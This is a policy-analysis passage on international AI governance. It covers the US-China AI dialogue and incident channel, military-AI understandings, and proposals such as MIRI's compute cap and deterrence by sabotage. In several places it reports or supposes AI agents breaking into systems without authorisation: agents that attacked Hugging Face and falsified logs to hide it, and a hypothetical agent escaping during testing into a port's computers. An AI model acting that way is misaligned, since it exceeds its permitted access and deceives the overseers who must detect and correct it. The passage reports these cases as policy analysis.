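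The United States has tried to turn this demand into exports. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered loans, technical volunteers and American systems that other countries could run within their borders. "They build it; it's yours," he said. He also criticised the Biden administration for putting partners such as India in a second tier. Later that year, the US government temporarily cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two best models and restricted chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, all of which had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These restrictions give any government that depends on American AI good reason to look for a second supplier.

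The International Atomic Energy Agency also attracted poorer countries with technical help, but it required safeguards on the projects it assisted. Kratsios offered AI exports without asking buyers for any safety commitment.

These countries also want a say in the rules. Only ten countries were represented at the leaders' session in Seoul, whereas every member of the United Nations can take part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel summarises the evidence in reports but doesn't prescribe policy. The dialogue's first meeting was planned for July 2026, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither body can make rules or covers military AI, but Kratsios still complained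 that the dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

### Was safety displaced, or did it move?

According to CSIS, civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were extremely disappointed by Paris, and the declarations support the groups' view that other goals displaced safety. Brookings thinks safety persisted through practical work on testing and standards. Bengio's group still publishes its report, safety institutes from several countries still meet as a network, and the OECD collects developers' accounts of how they manage risks.

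Britain fits the second view better. Its institute still works on extreme risks and has far more money than the American one. The work has also survived in the United States, but with little money and no permanent director, and the public no longer sees the results for particular models. The US government has also not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

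Technical work appeals to governments partly because it commits them to little. The British and American institutes test models with the developers' agreement, and neither can stop a release. When the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls. A summit declaration would not have given it that power, even in 2023, when leaders were most worried about catastrophe. The leaders who later dropped the subject stopped drawing public attention to safety, but they had made no binding commitments on it.

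## The United States and China: what the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, and since 2024 the two countries' leaders have agreed on a few points about AI. In November 2024 they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements are not treaties and do not limit the AI systems that either country may train.

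| Subject | Announced | Where the commitment is recorded | Step of traction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | November 2024 | White House account of the meeting | Adopted, with no checks |
| Government dialogue on AI | May and September 2026 | Statements by both governments | Adopted |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Statements by both governments | Adopted, without published rules |
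| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | A television interview | Discussed |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | A press conference | Discussed |

### How AI became a priority in Beijing

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

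The comparison is only partly right. Members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had started work on a national AI strategy in 2015, before either AlphaGo match, and the Obama administration had published its own AI plans in October 2016. AlphaGo probably made Chinese leaders more receptive to a proposal that experts were already preparing. China's plan gave rivalry as a reason, describing AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition.

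The plan's goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It also called for AI laws, ethical standards and ways to assess safety.

Later Chinese programmes have addressed dependence on foreign chips and the slow diffusion of AI through the economy, two weaknesses that would stand out under Ding and Dafoe's theory. A state fund for the chip industry, started in 2014, raised another 344 billion yuan in May 2024, after the United States had tightened its export controls. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" programme set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

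China also regulated AI earlier than the United States. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Their output must uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and officials softened a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The rules protect the Communist Party's control of information and leave companies free to train more powerful models, so they conflict very little with the aims of the 2017 plan.

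Abroad, China supports talks on AI safety but objects to being slowed down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. A slowdown that applied to both countries would be fairer than those controls, but it could keep China in second place if it began while American companies were ahead.

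### Nuclear decisions

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that military AI should be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner". Their officials had held AI talks in Geneva that May, but did not hold a second round under Biden.

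The United States had already promised in 2022, along with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by agreeing to this with China in Lima. China had not made this promise before. The promise is narrow because it still allows software to detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision, which satellites cannot verify.

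The promise was easy to give because few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be tempted to automate the decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if Moscow had been destroyed, although it kept a few officers in the process. China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and its leaders may have similar fears. The statement therefore rules out something a government might consider, though neither government is known to have planned it.

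### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo called the countries the "two leading AI powers" and said they should promote AI's development and improve its governance.

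The details came in September, when Xi visited Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), said the dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November. The fact sheet also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

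The leaders agreed on the dialogue in May, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's agent incidents, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They may explain the channel. Before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security.

The US government was careful to limit what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, had warned earlier in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

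On 10 November Bessent described a slightly more ambitious agenda. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has promised to test any particular model or to share the results.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

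The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

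The difference matters for weapons already in service. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about any military decision might forbid that automatic mode, whereas a rule about only major operations would not. The narrower rule would probably also allow a drone to choose its own targets, as long as a general had ordered the attack.

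Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed to Xi's proposal, which nearly repeats the wording of China's 2023 initiative. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but this pledge is also very general.

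No published text contains the understanding that Bessent described. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said that the White House had not yet released an account of the meeting. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

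Beijing has not confirmed the understanding, so the best evidence for it is Bessent's memory of the meeting. His account may be accurate, and Beijing may simply prefer not to publish a promise about its armed forces. One reason for caution is that China did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" for military AI at a conference in Seoul in September 2024.

Even a written promise to keep humans "involved" would need to define that word. If a system recommends 200 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 18 seconds for each, so a human is involved in every strike but can check almost nothing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

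Trump's remarks did little to clarify what he had agreed to. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

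### What would happen after an incident

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement left open which incidents count and what each government would tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed that autumn had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that the governments alert each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts and produce them earlier.

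Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

A hypothetical case shows how much has to work first. An agent escapes while an American company is testing it and gets into the computers that run a Chinese port. The company has to notice the escape, but the port might notice first, because the agent could hide its activity. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to do this by falsifying logs. The American government then needs the company to report the escape, but no federal law requires it to, and California's law normally gives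 developers 15 days to report to the state. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

American officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report incidents. He also thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. The governments have not said who will staff the channel. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's small testing centre.

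Finally, Chinese officials would have to believe the message. They could not easily tell an escaped agent from a deliberate American attack passed off as an escape. To convince them, the Americans might have to explain how the agent got in and what it could do, and that information would help China build a similar agent or find other weak points. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the governments protect such information. The governments have so far not announced what either must do after an alert, such as shutting the agent down, helping with repairs or not retaliating.

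A communication channel between the two governments also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The governments might find it harder to suspend a channel staffed by technicians for political reasons than one between defence ministers, but that depends on who gives the technicians their orders.

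### Why both governments could agree

None of these measures requires either country to give up a capability, open its laboratories or admit inspectors. Each government decides what to disclose, so there is little trade-off between transparency and security. Cheating also brings little advantage, because if one government conceals an incident, the other is no worse off than it was without a channel. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline was acceptable for much the same reasons.

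The chip dispute shows that the AI talks depended little on goodwill. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to CNA. The foreign ministry also objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had never shown another leader.

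Trump made some allowance for the meeting by putting off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports that CNA cites, and told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Bessent insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Both governments could hold this position only because the understanding does not affect the competition, whereas a limit on the size of new models would have affected it directly.

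National rivalry limited what the two governments agreed on, but domestic politics and prestige help explain why they agreed at all. James Chen, who teaches diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterm elections. A dialogue between the "two leading AI powers" also gives China recognition as an equal, which Brezhnev had wanted for the Soviet Union from Nixon in 1972. But these motives cannot explain all the agreements, because Trump agreed to the dialogue six months before the elections and the nuclear statement dates from Biden's presidency.

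### How far the talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most cooperation the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a version of the parity argument about the 1972 missile treaty. Neither a leader with a small advantage nor a follower who expects to catch up wants to freeze the race. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

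Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two governments to discuss risks and what each can do within its own system. VOA's experts do not expect the governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance or technological cooperation.

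Chinese academics have been more hopeful in public. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Wu Xinbo, who runs an institute there, said after Shenzhen that officials on both sides should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research was less optimistic, telling CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing could see the Americans fighting among themselves and did not know whom to talk to.

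Trump and Xi may soon have another chance to talk at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, which is due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Any progress on AI there is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the group, because the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two men to meet. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress convenes.

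## Proposals for binding international limits on frontier AI

Binding international limits on frontier AI exist only as proposals. Researchers have suggested an inspection agency, a joint laboratory, an agreement to stop advanced AI from spreading, and a cap on the computing power used to train any model. One group proposes relying on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Officials have discussed some of these ideas, but no government has publicly opened negotiations on any of them.

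### What researchers take from nuclear history

Most of these designs borrow from nuclear weapons policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and conclude from the Baruch Plan that a country will reject terms that lock in its rival's lead. The 1946 plans also make bold ideas easier to discuss, because they show that governments once seriously considered international ownership of a whole industry. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely.

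Her argument is stronger for warnings drawn from nuclear history than for the design of institutions. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, noted that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will protect their lead. That lesson holds whether or not AI is like uranium, but an inspection agency needs something that inspectors can count. The review is also not enough to judge how useful the analogy is, because Hatz left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations.

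Researchers often drew precedents from the 1940s in earlier works, but in recent ones they more often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing faster than researchers can find the right comparison.

### An agency, a laboratory or a club

In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a fuller version in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), in which the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would found the agency. Owners of large computing systems would report how much computation they ran, and later the hardware would report it automatically. The agency and its members would agree on a limit on computation, which would become law in each country. The agency could lower the limit if better algorithms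 allowed developers to do more with the same computation.

IAEA-style oversight of AI would require the United States and China to accept monitoring on their own soil that the nuclear powers mostly avoided. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. The precedent is therefore weakest for the two countries that matter most. Other critics in Hatz's review doubt that an agency could keep up with AI development or enforce its rules.

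A joint laboratory would replace national projects rather than inspect them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends giving one international project a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. One aim is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship with the help of its AI.

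Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring because any rival project would itself be a violation. The American consultants gave much the same reason in 1946. But the US government already owned the atomic plants then, whereas it would now have to take away several private companies' most valuable work. Finke adds that the project could become more powerful than a single member state, so few governments would want to create it.

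A non-proliferation regime would require much less of the leading states. In the version Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", a few countries would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading further and accept norms on its use. Under "Chips for Peace", a similar plan by Cullen O'Keefe, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together deny chips to countries that did not join.

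Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. They found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1963 test ban and the Outer Space Treaty fit that finding, because each left the superpowers a substitute. Smaller, specialised AI models could replace a frontier model for some purposes, but probably not for the ones that generals and investors care about most. NPT+ has the weakness that it would leave American and Chinese companies free to race each other.

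### A cap on training

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets specific limits on training, measured in operations (single calculations). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

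| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

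These limits are low. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would cost around a million dollars and is a tenth of the size at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap.

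Computation is only one source of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year:

Computation needed after n years = computation needed today ÷ 3ⁿ

At that rate, a run at the cap in a little over four years would match a run 100 times as large today, because 3⁴·² is about 100. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about a sevenfold gain by itself.

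The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper by MIRI's governance team, gives methods of spreading training across many sites as an example of research that would make checking harder. The paper does not settle exactly which research should be banned, so governments cannot yet know how much ordinary computer science they would be giving up.

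The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other countries. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with action to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

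### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single supplier, ASML. Under MIRI's draft, officials would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections. Inspectors would then need access to the chips to tell whether they were training a new model or running an old one. MIRI hopes tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later do some of this monitoring, but the technology is at an early stage.

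A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be up against. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so:

Days needed = operations ÷ (number of chips × 8.5 × 10¹⁹)

| Number of H100 chips | To reach 10²² | To reach 10²⁴ | To reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 760 | 4 hours | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

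Real training takes longer, because chips fail and developers must prepare data and run experiments. But the table shows a large difference between secret and open violations. A hidden group of 16 chips would need two years to reach the cap. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find groups that small, so a government might link a hundred of them and reach the cap in about a week. This risk is one reason to ban research on training across many sites.

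A government that expelled the inspectors from a large data centre could exceed the cap the same day and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks. Other countries would have little time to respond before it had a model better than any in existence, although exceeding the cap alone would not give it a decisive advantage, since companies have already trained many models above it. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the time needed for breakout to a decade or more, but it would also end most of the uses of AI that they want to preserve.

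Inspection would also reveal sensitive information. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models or what its military customers do with them. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a rival can count a country's explosives without making them less useful, but cyber weapons lose their value once a rival knows what they are. A device that, like the factory sensor under the INF Treaty, reported only limited information, in this case the number of computing operations, would reveal much less, though nobody has yet shown that it would satisfy a suspicious rival.

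Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker thinks AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification, which he has studied, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and his colleagues also favour controlling chips, but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that anyone can copy a finished model. Huawei's growing production adds to the difficulty because a tracking system would have to include Chinese factories as well as TSMC.

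The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that if AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in a conference version with the same title, still maintain that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim is now harder to defend because the draft would let companies keep running their best existing models.

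### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different approach called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the country attacked could still retaliate. As Hatz describes the idea, each country's data centres would be vulnerable to attack. Governments would have less reason to seek dominance through superintelligence because they could expect rivals to sabotage the project.

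Governments could deter each other from building dangerous AI by threatening to attack the projects, which would require no treaty or inspectors. The strategy that proposes this also fits American priorities, because it calls for making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI from rogue groups. But nuclear deterrence responds to an attack, which is hard to miss, while this form of deterrence would respond to progress in AI development, which is harder to detect. A government might strike a harmless project, or wait too long because the models improved gradually and no single step seemed to justify an attack.

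Credible counter-threats would also weaken the threat of sabotage. Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that countries could protect their data centres by threatening to retaliate against any attack. Actual sabotage could make later agreements harder, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did when inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium.

### What a leading country would give up

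The table compares the five designs from the point of view of a country with leading AI companies. The entries are rough because nobody has tried any of the designs.

| Design | Cost to national position | What inspection would reveal | Speed of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Depends on the limit | Where large computers are and how their owners use them | Hours to weeks |
| Joint laboratory | Its companies' most advanced work | The laboratory's methods, but little about other computing | Days to weeks, if the host seized the computers |
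| Non-proliferation | Some exports | Little about the leaders | Months for an outsider that had to build a data centre |
| Cap on training | Its lead, and further progress | Computers, training methods and researchers' work | Hours to weeks |
| Threatened sabotage | The chance of a secure monopoly | Whatever spies can find | Depends on how long it can hide the project |

Non-proliferation would require leading countries to give up the least, but it would also do the least to restrain competition between them. MIRI's cap would restrain that competition directly, but it would require them to give up the most, and a country could break out of it quickly. Each government would therefore have to trust its rival or be ready to act within days. A joint laboratory would make inspection easier but give an advantage to whichever country hosted its computers. Spreading the data centres among several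 countries, as the consultants of 1946 proposed for atomic plants, might reduce that advantage, provided that no single site was large enough to train a frontier model.

### Is AI too useful to limit?

The main objection to all these designs is that AI is much more like electricity than a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, chips are harder to withhold than plutonium, as smuggling into China shows, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas having any nuclear bomb, even an old one, changes how other countries treat its owner.

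If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value comes gradually, a government would lose some benefit under a cap set at any level, and the loss would grow each year as the forgone improvements added up. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Supporters reply that the limits would restrict only a small part of AI. MIRI's draft allows existing models and exempts uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the chip industry has a few chokepoints that governments could control. These replies address AI's generality better than its economic value, because investors expect much of that value to come from future general models, which the cap would prevent.

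Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". The dispute depends largely on this point. If some level of ability would bring catastrophe or permanent dominance, it could be worth giving up gradual gains to stay below it. But a government that expected dominance to protect it from punishment would also have more reason to cheat, which would make the limit harder to enforce.

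Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares different kinds of AI to different past technologies. He thinks a nuclear-style regime could suit AI that poses serious, widespread risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI became cheap, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better guide, and AI with minimal risks could be governed like the internet. On this view, falling training costs would weaken the case for a nuclear-style treaty even if the danger stayed the same.

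### When a limit would end

A government is more likely to accept a cap if it knows how the cap could end. In July 2026, Finke assumed that China and NATO members had agreed to cap the computation used in training, and examined possible conditions for raising the cap. He judges these "relaxation conditions" by whether they track the real danger, leave governments enough control, are easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties.

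The simple ways to end the cap have serious faults. If it ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the years before then preparing to race. If it ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not let it overrule them.

Finke recommends an initial five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely continue. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. MIRI would wait until researchers had years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence.

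Any member could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The notice period offers less protection against a member that already has the chips, because that member could break the cap in days without giving notice. Finke assumes that damage to its reputation would be the main deterrent for such a member, but this seems a weak penalty if the member expected to gain a lasting lead.

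### Requests from inside the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

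An open letter from employees of frontier AI companies asked only for the means to slow AI development later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported it as a call to slow development. Mowshowitz thinks the limited request helped the letter win support, because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

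Amodei went further two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though without stopping. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
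2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to keep China behind by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to it and stopping the theft and copying of American models. These conditions make the plan easier to defend in Washington but harder for Beijing to accept. A coordinated slowdown could also benefit Anthropic by preserving its position among the leaders. The first step is better evidence of sincerity than the other two because it exposes the company to outsiders before its rivals have done the same.

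Altman agreed with Amodei and promised similar access at OpenAI, but neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Later that month Trump signed the White House Accord, which includes outside auditors who resemble Amodei's evaluators but does not slow AI development.

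Public opinion gives politicians some room to act. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data from most countries are sparse. The Americans who told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing "too fast" did not necessarily support a treaty that would bring inspections and economic costs.

Researchers' fears are also easier to measure than their views on treaties. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The question assumed that AI could already outperform people at every task. Finke suggests asking experts in the United States and China which dangers worry them and which remedies they favour, though he expects contradictory answers at first. A survey of officials would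 reveal more than their public statements, because they may be more open to limits in private or may support them only while they expect the other side to refuse.

### Preparing to regulate

Some advocates have adapted their proposals to what governments already want. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build up the ability to regulate AI now, but avoid heavy rules until they know more. They assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that national security will eventually require some regulation of it, and that a capable regulator takes a long time to build.

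Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, tests before release, better security for models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Governments would also share information with close allies. Winter and Bullock say these measures would place only "negligible burdens" on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

These measures appeal to a government that wants to stay ahead. Secure models are harder for China to steal, and officials can learn from tests what their own companies can do. Some of the measures would also help enforce a later treaty, since MIRI's draft depends on whistleblowers and officials who understand AI. MIRI proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the cap later.

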